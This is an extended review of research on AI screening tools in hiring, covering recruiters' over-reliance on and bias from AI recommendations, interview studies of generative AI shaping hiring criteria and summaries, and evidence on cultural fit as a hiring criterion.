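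Collins draws a different lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters using a tool that was right 85% of the time made the right decision 74% of the time, so the employer would have done better on this task to let the tool decide. Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort will find the right answer, but the unaided recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

However, that argument depends on the task. Dell'Acqua told recruiters to judge only mathematical ability, so the tool's target variable was exactly what the employer wanted, which is rare in real hiring.

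A rough estimate from the averages is that recruiters accepted about half of the 85% tool's mistakes and overruled about a fifth of its correct recommendations. By the same method, they accepted only about one in 20 of the 75% tool's mistakes. That is hard to believe of people who were wrong 28% of the time on their own, so either the tool's mistakes were unusually easy to spot or the 53% figure is too low.

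Experienced recruiters gained more than less experienced ones from the weaker tool, but less from the practically perfect one. Compared with having no AI, the practically perfect tool raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters and 11 among more experienced ones. The 75% tool raised it by about 3 points among experienced recruiters and by almost nothing among the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this pattern to experienced recruiters' greater willingness to think for themselves. That willingness is useful only if their own judgement adds something, and in the hiring records that Hoffman and colleagues studied, recruiters who more often overruled a job test made worse hires.

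### Whether people amplify or dampen bias

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people passed on most of the tool's bias. Other studies have found that whether people do this depends on the tool.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) collected 38,400 judgements from online workers in 2019 for *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. Each worker read eight short biographies and picked the four that belonged to people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four belonged to people in an easily confused occupation, such as physician. The researchers removed names as far as they could, but pronouns still revealed gender. Each occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

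Some workers had no advice. Others saw recommendations from a simple model based on which words a biography contains, from a neural network, or from a program that picked at random. The two trained models correctly identified 78% to 89% of the people in each occupation. Workers identified 52% to 61% on their own. A trained model's advice raised this to 61% to 75%, which was still below what the models achieved alone. Random advice did not significantly reduce workers' accuracy.

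The effects on gender bias were less consistent. The table shows how much more often each group correctly identified women than men, in percentage points. A negative number means the group correctly identified men more often.

| Who chose | Paralegals | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | +9 | −6 (not significant) |
| Word model alone | +23 | −16 |
| Workers with the word model | +15 | −16 |
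| Neural network alone | +11 | −7 |
| Workers with the neural network | +3 (not significant) | −3 (not significant) |

Workers were more biased with the word model than without it. With the neural network, they were less biased than either unaided workers or the network alone. Peng and colleagues describe the network as unbiased, although their results include significant gender gaps for three of the six occupations. Some of the differences may be noise. Workers given random advice had a 13-point gap in favour of male surgeons, about twice the gap among unaided workers, even though the random picks had no significant gender bias.

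Workers were more likely to go along with the word model's mistakes. When it was wrong, their decisions matched its advice 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network and 56% to 67% for random advice. These figures include agreement that would have occurred without the advice. Across all decisions, right and wrong, workers who saw no advice matched the trained models 51% to 61% of the time.

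Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the word model more because they found it easier to understand. The experiment did not test this explanation, and workers saw only the recommendations, not how either model worked. Both models are much older than today's language models, so the experiment is better evidence about people than about current tools.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied a real recruitment platform instead of running a laboratory experiment. They compared candidate lists that recruiters compiled by searching a database, lists from automatic matching, and lists produced by combining the two methods. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the purely automatic ones, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. This supports human review, although recruiters who choose candidates themselves face a different task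 from reviewers who start with a biased recommendation.

People may be more likely to reduce the effect of a tool's bias if they have their own reasons for preferring one candidate. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had almost no such reasons, because the candidates were equally qualified, while the online workers in Peng's experiment could look for evidence of the right occupation. Noticing the bias may also matter. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish candidates and relied less on the recommendations when they noticed the bias. No experiment has varied both the quality of the candidates and the visibility of the bias, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

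### Remedies for over-reliance

Training is the remedy that has been tested most directly in hiring. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés and the rest take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures into categories, here to detect unconscious links between race and social status. Employers already use similar tests in bias training.

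Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates over white ones for high-paid jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-paid jobs. The overall pattern is statistically significant, but none of the separate comparisons is. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) therefore oversimplifies when it reports that bias dropped by 13%. The shift is also an average across all types of advice, including no advice, so it is not clear evidence that people became better at resisting a biased tool. If a tool already favoured candidates who defy the stereotype, the same shift would increase the imbalance.

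Participants' scores on the association test did not predict their choices. Any benefit may come from being reminded of stereotypes, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders could also work.

Practice with a tool might also help. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters learned to work better with the 75% tool, but their lead over unaided recruiters was about 3 points in both halves of the main task. Accuracy also rose over time among recruiters without AI, so the improvement may have had little to do with the tool. Every recruiter had the same practice rounds with feedback, so the experiment cannot show what effect the practice had.

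Explanations have had mixed results in other kinds of work. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but the benefit often depended on the type of explanation, and in one study explanations were more valuable when the task was difficult. None of the hiring experiments described here compared advice with and without an explanation. If Peng and colleagues are right about why people followed the word model, advice that is easier to understand may also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

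Another option is to have people decide before they see the advice. The closest evidence comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples for disease. They were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Deciding first can therefore protect reviewers from bad recommendations, but it can also stop them from learning from good ones. Even so, some pathologists made errors they were unlikely to have made without the AI. Deciding first also removes most of the time an employer would save, because recruiters have to read every application before seeing the score.

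A tool can also supply evidence for and against a decision without recommending one. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, people who used such a tool did not differ significantly from the control group in how much evidence they required. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received recommendations, and were not significantly more accurate.

Describing a tool less confidently may persuade people to look harder. Dell'Acqua's instructions for the two imperfect tools described the 85% tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% tool as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins points out that this wording, rather than the difference in accuracy, may have caused the extra effort. If so, an employer could keep the better tool and describe it more modestly, but nobody has tested this. The gain from the extra effort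 was also small, since recruiters who spent 50% longer on each application were only about 3 points more accurate than those with no tool.

A more direct remedy is to correct the tool. When Wilson and colleagues made the advice neutral, people's choices were even, so removing a bias from the recommendations might also remove it from the final decisions. An employer must first find the bias, which is the purpose of model audits.

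### How far the experiments apply to recruiters

Most participants in the experiments by Wilson and by Peng were not professional recruiters. Wilson and colleagues paid theirs a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody had to work with the person they chose. Some were inattentive, and before exclusions participants picked the plainly unqualified candidate in 15% of trials. The researchers also discarded more than 400 trials because of an error in how often the simulated tool had recommended each group.

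Dell'Acqua's results give limited reason to expect professional recruiters to be more careful. The recruiters in that experiment had at least a year of experience and a financial incentive to be accurate, and they did not know they were in an experiment, yet they still failed to match the 85% tool. However, a $20 bonus is a small incentive compared with the prospect of working for years with someone unsuitable.

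The résumés were artificial too. Wilson and colleagues used ChatGPT to write theirs and had 40 people check that the candidates were about equally qualified. They also removed employment dates, because the checkers had used them to judge quality. These steps let them isolate the effect of race but also removed information a recruiter might have used to disagree with the tool. In a real applicant pool, candidates would differ more, so a biased recommendation would more often conflict with the reviewer's own view.

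Wilson and colleagues set the limit of four minutes for five résumés to match real screening, and Dell'Acqua's unaided recruiters were faster still, at 20 seconds per application. Time pressure may still matter. In the pathology study, it seemed to worsen the consequences of following wrong advice, although it did not make people follow such advice more often.

Correcting the tool was easier in the laboratory than it is at work in one respect. Participants saw every candidate, including those the tool had not recommended, and could choose any of them just as easily, while many recruiters see only a shortlist.

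## Interviews with recruiters: who shapes the decision

In most of the laboratory experiments, the tool gives its advice just before the person chooses. At work, software also contributes much earlier, and recruiters' accounts help show how. From September to December 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. Most were recruiters, with one to 27 years of experience, and a few were senior managers, including a chief executive. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers encouraged participants to reconstruct how they made their most recent hire.

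Most participants said they alone controlled their hiring decisions. They also said AI wrote the job criteria, interview questions and scoring guides, and summarised what candidates said. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of the decision because it shapes what people base their decisions on without appearing to decide anything.

### Who took part

The researchers messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, of whom 41 were interested and 19 took part. The other three participants came through acquaintances and referrals. Everyone had to have used generative AI for hiring in their current job or a recent one, so the study leaves out recruiters who never adopted it. People who volunteer to discuss AI for an hour may be keener on it, or more worried about it, than their colleagues. Recruiters whose employers forbid such conversations probably stayed away, and three of the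 22 participants withheld details because of company policy.

A sample like this can show that a practice exists and how the people involved explain it, but not how common it is. Careless checking is embarrassing, so participants had some reason to exaggerate how carefully they check AI output. This makes their admissions of not checking more believable. But the researchers did not watch anyone work, and they could not tell whether a different scoring guide or summary would have led to a different hire.

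### One hire, step by step

The hire below combines practices from several participants at different companies. It shows how the steps can fit together, and may not be typical.

The process begins when the hiring manager tells the recruiter what the job involves. Software transcribes their conversation, sorts it into themes, and drafts interview questions and a rubric of criteria for scoring candidates. A director of recruitment who used Google's Gemini this way said his team didn't have to edit the results much. Another director's software looked for patterns among people the company had already spoken to and used those patterns to create an ideal profile, a job description and an interview plan.

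Next, an AI agent screens the applications. One senior recruiter said that her agent approved 15% of applicants and that she could move them to an interview "almost blindly". Another participant (P18) used an in-house tool to filter candidates and saw no need to double-check the ones it removed.

A recruiter then interviews the remaining candidates. P18 often recruited for technical jobs that she did not fully understand, so she had AI write the screening questions and compared herself to someone reading from a prompter. Software takes notes during the interview and then summarises the answers, and the recruiter puts the summary in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. A recruiter who did this said people very rarely went back to the transcript.

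The hiring manager reads the files and makes the final choice. By then, software has drafted the criteria, removed most of the applicants, suggested the questions and selected which answers the manager will read.

A mistake at the first step can persist through all the later ones. The director who used Gemini said his team once scored candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had reviewed. The seventh item didn't belong, and the interviewers had asked nothing about it, but it still affected the ranking. Suppose a rubric has seven items, each worth up to five points. Candidate A scores 24 on the six valid items and candidate B scores 22. On the seventh, A gets one point and B gets four because B happened to mention the subject. B wins by 26 to 25, and a hiring manager who carefully compares the totals will choose the wrong person.

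People also made such mistakes before generative AI. Fuller and colleagues found in 2020 that many employers reuse old job postings, and a rubric drafted from a fresh conversation with the manager could well be better than one copied from an old file. Surati and colleagues did not compare the two. One plausible difference is that recruiters have to think about every item in a rubric they write but can skim one that is given to them.

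The evidence is also stronger for AI summaries, which several participants described using, than for unchecked filtering, which very few described. An appendix to the study lists candidate filtering among the functions that participants did not explicitly mention using, which contradicts the accounts of the two recruiters quoted above. The reason may be that the list covers commercial products, while these recruiters used an in-house tool and a service that the study does not name.

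### What recruiters mean by control

The recruiter whose agent approved 15% of applicants said she still felt in control because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to do. Setting the criteria does give her control, just as a manager can give an assistant clear instructions and stay in control without repeating the work. But that control depends on the instructions expressing what she wants and on the agent following them. To find out if either had failed, she would have to check some of the 85% of applicants the agent didn't approve. She would have even less control if AI had also drafted the criteria.

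Other participants kept their sense of control by defining "decision" narrowly. One said that an interview tool made no decisions because it only produced a transcript, but also used the tool to find everything a candidate had said about pay. The director with the faulty rubric said his company did not use AI for any "real decisions", although it used AI in all the work around choosing candidates and "a little bit in the picking". If only the final choice counts as a decision, a recruiter can honestly say that AI decides nothing, however much it contributed to that choice.

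Some participants also believed that people should make the decision. *Hiring Algorithms and Choice* defends a similar view on philosophical grounds, arguing that interviewing candidates has value as a way of choosing them even if an algorithm predicts their performance better. This argument gives little support to an employer whose managers approve whatever the software ranks first, because those managers are hardly choosing.

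### When people go against the tool

Studies of older tools describe more open conflict. Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed 15 recruiters and other personnel staff in 2020, mostly in North America, for *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (2021). One recruiter had approved so many profiles of Google employees that his search software stopped suggesting anyone else, and he had no precise way to correct it. Another avoided rating the suggestions because she shared an account and feared changing her colleagues' results. She preferred to write her own keyword searches, but noticed that recruiting websites were removing that option. Recruiters can therefore lose control when a supplier redesigns its product, even if their employer never decided to delegate more.

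The same study describes a recruiter of technical staff who kept losing strong candidates because they refused to take an automated assessment. He sometimes skipped it and asked the questions himself, and one of those candidates became the best hire he had made. His experience shows why an employer might allow exceptions, but people tend to remember their successes, and in the hiring records that Hoffman and colleagues studied, recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. He also made his exceptions for candidates who had not taken the assessment, rather than for candidates who had scored badly on it. An analyst at another company told Li, Lassiter and colleagues that low scorers were rarely reconsidered.

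Recruiters may also override a tool for bad reasons. In *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 American recruiters between October 2020 and August 2021 who used software to search for potential applicants. Most departed from its suggestions when they thought they knew better than the software what the employer wanted. Some of that knowledge was useful, but some concerned things an employer should not ask for. A finance recruiter was told to find people who would "feel comfortable" in East Asia, and understood this as an indirect request for Asian candidates only. A legal recruiter said she would not send her best candidate to a conservative law firm if that person's profile had a banner supporting Black Lives Matter. Others used graduation dates to estimate age.

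In these cases the recruiters had plenty of agency and used it to exclude people for reasons unrelated to ability. Following the software more closely might have been fairer, but Fernandez Cruz did not examine whether the software was biased.

Interviews rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, whereas observation can show what they do. For *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) spent 726 hours over seven months observing a multinational company that had begun using AI to select graduate trainees in Europe. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 places. Applicants played games designed to measure their traits, and an algorithm scored how closely they matched the company's top performers, as measured by appraisal scores. The personnel team wanted to keep a human in the loop, so recruiters rejected applicants by hand, but they applied a fixed pass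 mark to the algorithm's scores, which left them little to judge.

The pass mark did not stay fixed. Recruiters could require a match of at least 85% for a popular programme in Germany, but not for a less popular one in Britain, and they made exceptions for individuals who had narrowly missed the mark. These changes gave recruiters back some influence but worried the personnel manager, who thought a fair process should treat everyone alike.

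Hiring managers had less room to make exceptions. A sales manager wanted to hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30% on the games. The personnel team refused for the sake of consistency. The manager had watched the intern work, which was probably better evidence than a game score, but he may also have favoured someone he liked. Other managers feared that the company would end up with people who were all alike, and began to concentrate on traits the games did not measure. This could make the games and the managers' assessments more useful together, since they would overlap less.

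Eventually the personnel manager, who questioned the algorithm, argued with the head of the analytics team, who questioned the assessors. Assessors had turned down some applicants with match scores of 92%, while an applicant who had skipped the algorithm by mistake received an offer even though his scores would have led to a rejection. Neither manager could settle the matter because nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have performed at work, a problem known as selective labels.

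People in the business can also influence a tool while developers are building it. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021), a separate two-year study of a large international organisation, found that developers who set out to exclude hiring experts' knowledge from a machine-learning system ended up alternating between excluding and including it. A tool's recommendations may therefore reflect some of the judgement it was supposed to replace.

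Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment* describes a study of a large Swedish food retailer where managers dropped a disproportionate number of people with non-European names from a list made by an algorithm. Applicants for jobs such as checkout and warehouse work answered questions about the requirements and took a personality test, and some also took a problem-solving test. The algorithm listed those who qualified, and managers chose whom to interview. People with non-European names had test results as good as everyone else's, and the list included a proportionate number of them. Managers invited women in proportion to their share of the list. The company's older process, in which managers handled every step, had produced more diversity.

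In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) attribute most of the decline to how managers responded to the algorithm, not to bias in the algorithm. In the laboratory experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people mostly passed on the bias in a tool's advice, but in this study the managers seem to have added bias to a list that had little. The researchers compared records from the two processes but didn't assign vacancies at random, so other differences may have contributed. The records also don't show why the managers chose as they did. Bursell suggests that managers who run the whole process may create diversity in their own way, even if they don't always pick the applicants with the best results. Interviews with those managers could test that idea.

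### Pressure to adopt

Many of the recruiters in the 2025 interviews did not feel they had freely chosen to use AI. One participant's company had set every department a goal of using AI to be more productive in the following year, and had asked staff to look for ways to use it more. Another said their company was asking them to use it. A director of recruitment expected companies that did not use AI to die. Pressure also came from colleagues. A chief executive recalled wondering whether the company ChatGPT account that staff were demanding was really necessary.

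The recruiters whom Li, Lassiter and colleagues interviewed five years earlier seem to have had more choice. One bought search software with his own money after his employer refused to pay for it, while another stopped using such software because he could do the same work himself in a little more time. According to a vice-president, recruiters at one multinational objected to a chatbot that asked applicants the same screening questions as they did. The vice-president thought the recruiters felt threatened, but the researchers did not hear from the recruiters themselves.

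Applicants' use of AI adds to the pressure. Participants in Surati and colleagues' study said that people now apply for jobs they would once have ruled out, and one had seen a salesperson apply to be a content editor. As applications increase, recruiters turn to filters, which applicants try to get past by using AI to match their résumés to the job advertisement. Galdin and Silbert's figures from Freelancer.com support the first part of this account.

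Recruiters have become suspicious of résumés that match the job advertisement very closely. P18 said she now digs into the experience of candidates who seem perfect, and another participant treated words in bold type as a warning sign. Surati and colleagues don't report testing whether such signs are reliable, and an honest applicant can easily tailor a résumé or put a keyword in bold by hand. An applicant who tailors a résumé to get past the software may therefore lose out with the recruiter. Some recruiters responded by relying more on their instincts about who would fit in.

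### Time saved

Surati and colleagues conclude that AI brought only marginal gains in efficiency, but participants' views varied. One said it could save 60% of the working day, and another said it had helped massively. Some found that writing a precise enough prompt took longer than doing the task, and some still searched for candidates by hand because they got better results. One recruiter sometimes felt that the searches ChatGPT wrote for her weren't working, but often she just tried the tool again later.

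Both kinds of report can be true, because a recruiter can save time on each application without saving any overall. If software halves the time needed to read an application but the number of applications doubles, the recruiter works as long as before. Recruiters also spend some of their time on new tasks, such as checking whether an applicant is a real person.

The study's claim that AI has not led to better hires is weaker. It depends heavily on P18, who said that no recruiter's numbers had "gone through the roof" and that her field was seeing a lot of turnover. She blamed the turnover on candidates who used AI to look more qualified than they were, so the turnover is weak evidence about the recruiters' own tools. Field experiments by Jabarian and Henkel and by Aka and colleagues provide better evidence on outcomes, and they found gains from AI interviews. Most of the recruiters in the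 2025 study used AI for other purposes, such as drafting and summarising, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Skills lost and gained

Participants described several skills they were using less. The chief executive no longer wanted to read full résumés and compared them to books. P18 realised she would know much more about the technologies she recruited for if she took a training course instead of asking AI to suggest questions. A recruiter with one year of experience was trying to depend less on ChatGPT because she feared she could not do her job without it. When the researchers asked her which tasks AI should never do, she could not think of any.

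AI also taught some recruiters new things. ChatGPT wrote spreadsheet formulas for one senior recruiter and explained why they did or didn't work, and she can now write some herself. P18, who also reported learning less because of AI, had it explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language. This helped her talk to candidates who might hang up on a recruiter who mispronounced a technology's name.

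None of this measures how much skill recruiters have lost. Someone who dislikes reading résumés may still do it well, and a newcomer who never learned the skill has not lost it. The interview guide also included a direct question about whether participants had lost skills by relying on AI, but no matching question about skills gained. To measure the loss, researchers would need to test how well recruiters work without AI, ideally before and after they start using it.

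The harm to an employer depends on which skills recruiters lose. If a recruiter was never good at predicting performance from a résumé, losing practice at it may barely affect the quality of the shortlist. But recruiters need some of the same knowledge to notice when a tool is wrong. In the case of the faulty rubric, the director wanted his staff to recognise that an item had nothing to do with the job, and they missed it. Junior recruiters may be most at risk, because they could spend years approving AI drafts without learning to write a good rubric themselves.

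### What passes between recruiters and hiring managers

A written list of requirements is often a poor guide to what a hiring manager wants, so recruiters use conversation to learn more. Lashkari and Cheng (2023), in *Finding the Magic Sauce*, interviewed ten people who had made hiring decisions in the technology industry and eight job seekers. One recruiter liked to show a hiring team three very different candidates, because the team's choice revealed what it was looking for. The same recruiter had seen managers hire people with none of the qualifications the managers had originally listed. Another remembered working by trial and error at first, with a broad idea of each job but little sense of its daily challenges.

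This is a problem for early filtering, because a tool that applies the manager's first list of requirements to the whole pool removes the people who might have changed the manager's mind. The recruiter can't show the team three different types of candidate if the tool has let only one type through.

In the interviews by Surati and colleagues, recruiters still had the first conversation about the job with hiring managers, but software now turned that conversation into criteria and questions. A transcript is more complete than a recruiter's notes, and it lets the recruiter listen instead of writing. But a recruiter who drafts the criteria may notice that two of the manager's wishes conflict and go back to ask about it. If software drafts them, both wishes may end up on the rubric without anyone asking the manager about the conflict.

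Something similar can happen after the interviews. If a recruiter prompts the tool to summarize a candidate's experience with large clients, the summary may leave out that the candidate seemed unsure about the travel. The recruiter could mention this to the hiring manager in conversation, and the manager might reply that the job no longer involves much travel. A manager who receives only a file has fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding, although the two can still talk.

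Less informal contact could also do some good. The finance recruiter in the study by Fernandez Cruz learned of the preference for Asian candidates through a hint, and managers may be more reluctant to give such hints in a meeting that software is recording. But they could make these requests somewhere else.

There is very little evidence on how reduced contact between recruiters and hiring managers affects hiring. None of these studies measured how often the two groups talked before and after a tool was introduced, or compared the people they hired. Recruiters did tell Lashkari and Cheng that they feared losing human contact, but they meant contact with candidates.

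The evidence is weak, but recruiters who are cut off from hiring managers may rely more on software and formal criteria. Six of the 42 recruiters whom Fernandez Cruz interviewed kept strictly to the written requirements. One of them worked for a staffing agency, knew little about the company he was recruiting for, and relied on keyword searches. Distance cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the six also described hiring managers who set strict rules and wanted to be more involved in the search. An employer could find out more by choosing a random half of its vacancies and having recruiters and managers discuss a few varied applications for each before any filtering. It could then compare the two halves on how often managers reject the shortlist and how long the new employees stay.

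## Cultural fit: what it measures and what is lost by leaving it out

Recruiters often complain that screening tools ignore cultural fit. HRreview's *AI hiring tools 'risk filtering out top talent' as recruiters raise concerns* reports that most recruiters in a 2026 survey by the jobs site CV-Library said AI struggles to identify it, and 35% believed they were losing top talent because AI lacked human judgement. These are opinions, and recruiters rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed. Most recruiters in the Philippine field experiment expected AI interviews to be worse than their own, but then gave them higher marks. The complaint is justified only if fit predicts something the employer wants and someone can judge it before hiring.

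### Three meanings of fit

Recruiters use "fit" to mean at least three things. One is how well an applicant's values and ways of working match those of the whole organisation. Psychologists call this person–organisation fit and usually measure it by comparing values. For example, a person who likes to decide things alone may be unhappy in a company that sends every decision to a committee.

"Fit" can also mean the ability to work well with a particular team or supervisor, which doesn't always require similarity. *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) describes research in which people were more attracted to teammates whose extraversion complemented their own, so a talkative applicant may suit a quiet team.

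Finally, an applicant may "fit" because they resemble the interviewer in background, tastes or manner. Interviewers can easily mistake this resemblance for shared values, since a common hobby comes up in the first few minutes and values may take months to show.

Specialists haven't settled what fit is or how best to measure it either. *Person-Organization Fit Theory and Research* (Kristof-Brown, Schneider and Su, 2024) still lists both questions among the field's "conundrums".

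### What fit with an organisation predicts

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, give the best estimates for person–organisation fit. Kristof-Brown and colleagues covered 172 studies of various kinds of fit. *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006) examines whether employers should select people for person–organisation fit. The table shows the correlations from both, corrected for measurement error.

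| Outcome | Kristof-Brown and colleagues | Arthur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | .44 | .36 |
| Commitment to the organisation | .51 | .31 |
| Overall job performance | .07 | .15 |
| Performance of core tasks | .13 | .10 |
| Helping colleagues and similar extra effort | .27 | .22 |
| Lower staff turnover | .14 | .24 |

People who fit in tend to like their jobs, but they perform only slightly better. If an employer picks the better-fitting of two random applicants, that person will be the better performer about 52% of the time if the correlation between fit and performance is .07, and about 55% if it is .15, compared with 50% for a random pick. Arthur and colleagues cite much higher correlations for other predictors, such as .40 for interpersonal skills assessed in a highly structured interview, which would make the pick right about 63% of the time. A third meta-analysis,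 *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, also found weak to moderate relationships that depended on how researchers measured fit.

Some of the better results may be partly inflated because the same people rated both fit and the outcome. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of .45 between fit and extra effort when the same people rated both, but only .06 when different people did. On the other hand, all the performance studies that Arthur and colleagues found covered existing employees. The worst misfits may never have applied or may already have left, so fit could matter more among applicants than these figures suggest.

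The results for turnover are more useful to an employer. Suppose 30% of new employees leave within a year. With a correlation of .14, about 25% of the better-fitting half would leave, compared with 35% of the other half. With .24, the figures would be about 21% and 39%. That could save a lot of money where training is expensive. Arthur and colleagues found a higher correlation of .38 when researchers measured fit by values alone, but from only five studies with 942 people. But Kristof-Brown and colleagues found almost no relationship between fit and length of service (.03), so the evidence on retention is mixed.

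In the skill-and-fit calculation, a tool that ignored fit lost about a fifth of the possible gain. Fit had a correlation of about .43 with an applicant's value in that example, several times its correlation with performance in the meta-analyses. An employer that cares only about performance would therefore probably lose much less than a fifth. One that cares about turnover or morale could lose more.

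Arthur and colleagues advise against selecting people by fit unless the employer has shown that its fit measure works for its own jobs. They point out that a fit measure used in hiring is an employment test like any other, so the employer may have to justify it if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The US federal guidelines accept performance and length of service as evidence but do not list job satisfaction.

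### How interviewers judge fit

Most of this research compares people with organisations on values, goals or personality, but interviewers may mean something else by fit. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for leading American investment banks, law firms and consultancies between 2006 and 2008, and spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department. More than half of the interviewees called fit the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. They usually meant what applicants did outside the office and how they came across. They regarded skill with clients as a separate quality that a firm could teach.

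About four-fifths of the interviewers used some version of the "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would want to be stuck in an airport with the applicant. Many said they spent so much time at work that they wanted colleagues who could be friends. Interviewers often looked for something in common during the opening small talk. Some saw themselves as representative of the firm and assumed that an applicant who got on with them would get on with everyone.

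Fit also affected who got an interview. Rivera showed recruiters several invented résumés, including one for "Blake", a law student with good enough grades and relevant work experience. A hiring manager at one law firm rejected him because his sports (lacrosse, squash and rowing) did not suit her "rough and tumble" colleagues. A manager at an investment bank chose him because he played lacrosse. At the firm where Rivera did fieldwork, a real candidate did well on a business problem but did not advance to the second round after a manager called him too intellectual, citing his interest in 18th-century literature and avant-garde film.

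The firms had a business reason for assessing fit. Most new employees left within four years, and managers believed that people who resembled their colleagues would stay longer. Rivera studied how the firms chose people but did not study how long those people stayed, so the study cannot show whether the managers were right.

Rivera chose a setting where culture was likely to matter. The applicants came from prestigious universities and had similar qualifications, so interviewers had little else to distinguish them. Supermarket managers hiring cashiers may care much less about hobbies. Rivera was not allowed to sit in on interviews, and relied on interviewers' accounts of them and on the meetings where interviewers argued over candidates.

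The meta-analysis by Kristof-Brown and colleagues suggests that the problem extends beyond elite firms. Job offers correlated .50 with perceived fit, but only .03 with fit that researchers calculated by comparing the applicant's characteristics with the organisation's. Each figure is based on only six studies. Interviewers may also rate fit more generously when they already want to hire someone, which would raise the first correlation. Even so, if interviewers had been good at detecting the kind of fit that researchers measure, the second should have been well above zero.

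### What an employer might lose

The main reason to consider fit is its link to turnover, but the correlation is highest in studies that measured fit by values alone. An interviewer's impression is a poor substitute for measuring values if it mostly reflects shared hobbies. Applicants can also guess which values an employer wants to hear about, so it is harder to get honest answers before hiring than after.

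Teamwork is another reason to consider cultural fit. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found small correlations between performance and fit with the work group (.19) and with the supervisor (.18), though both were higher than the correlation for fit with the organisation (.07). Fit with the work group also had a correlation of .42 with satisfaction with co-workers. A tool that compares résumés with a job advertisement has no information about the group. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she knew a team's "microculture" and could tell who would suit it, while AI could not.

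That recruiter may be right, but if a tool ignores fit at the first stage, people can still consider it later. In the skill-and-fit example, the candidates the tool chose were a slightly worse fit than average, but about eight in every 100 would still be more than one standard deviation above average in fit. A hiring manager with two vacancies could choose from those eight. The loss is more serious if the shortlist has only three or four names, or if the tool also makes the final choice.

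Hiring managers also know things about the work that aren't in the job description. A manager might know that the team has just lost the only person willing to train newcomers. This is a good reason to prefer a patient applicant, and the manager can add patience to the criteria and have interviewers ask every applicant about it. If a manager can't say what makes someone a poor fit, nobody else can check whether the reason relates to the job.

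### What an employer might gain

Leaving fit out could reduce favouritism, because applicants from poorer families are less likely to have had expensive hobbies or to share an interviewer's university experiences. Fernandez Cruz found that recruiters judged cultural fit from visual and written cues in online profiles before meeting the person. In a Kellogg Insight article, Rivera says that hiring for fit can improve retention and productivity when done well, but that most organisations do it badly and end up with "a copy of your existing employees".

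The harm seems to come more from loose judgements than from the idea of matching values. Arthur and colleagues cite a study of firefighters in which the average difference between Black and white people was 0.39 standard deviations on a measure of fit, compared with 1.05 on a traditional multiple-choice test. Replacing the fit measure with that test would have made things worse for Black applicants. But this is a single study that did not specify which aspects of fit it measured, and Arthur and colleagues found hardly any other research on group differences.

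An employer may also lose the benefit of leaving fit out of the software if people consider it at the next stage. At the Swedish food retailer, managers dropped many of the people with non-European names whom the algorithm had listed. Nobody knows whether fit was the reason, but removing a criterion from the software did not control what the managers considered.

### Whether software can measure fit

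Researchers have measured one kind of cultural fit from employees' writing at work. *Enculturation Trajectories* used 10.24 million internal emails from a medium-sized technology firm to track how closely each employee's language matched that of colleagues. The measure predicted how well people did at the firm. Employees who adapted quickly at the start were less likely to be dismissed, though no less likely to resign.

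This method is of little use for screening, because applicants have not yet exchanged emails with their future colleagues. The study also suggests not putting too much weight on fit when hiring, because some people who start out different learn how the firm communicates. An employer that screened them out would never find out that they could adapt.

Matching language is also different from sharing values. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* distinguishes between sharing an organisation's values and accurately perceiving its "cultural code". Its theory links shared values to the decision to stay or leave, and accurate perception to the ability to talk like one's peers. A new employee could therefore talk like their peers and still resign because they dislike the company's values. A fit score based on language might miss shared values, the aspect of fit with the most promising correlation with turnover.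 The score would be even less informative if a language model had written the application.

Suppliers of tests and games usually compare an applicant's traits with those of successful employees instead. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that fit with an organisation correlated with job satisfaction at only .08 when measured by personality, compared with .51 when measured by values. The personality figure comes from five small studies, and suppliers may have better measures today, but an employer should ask for evidence. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) warns that it is often unclear whether the traits software infers are valid, and that relying too much on culture fit risks making a workforce more alike.

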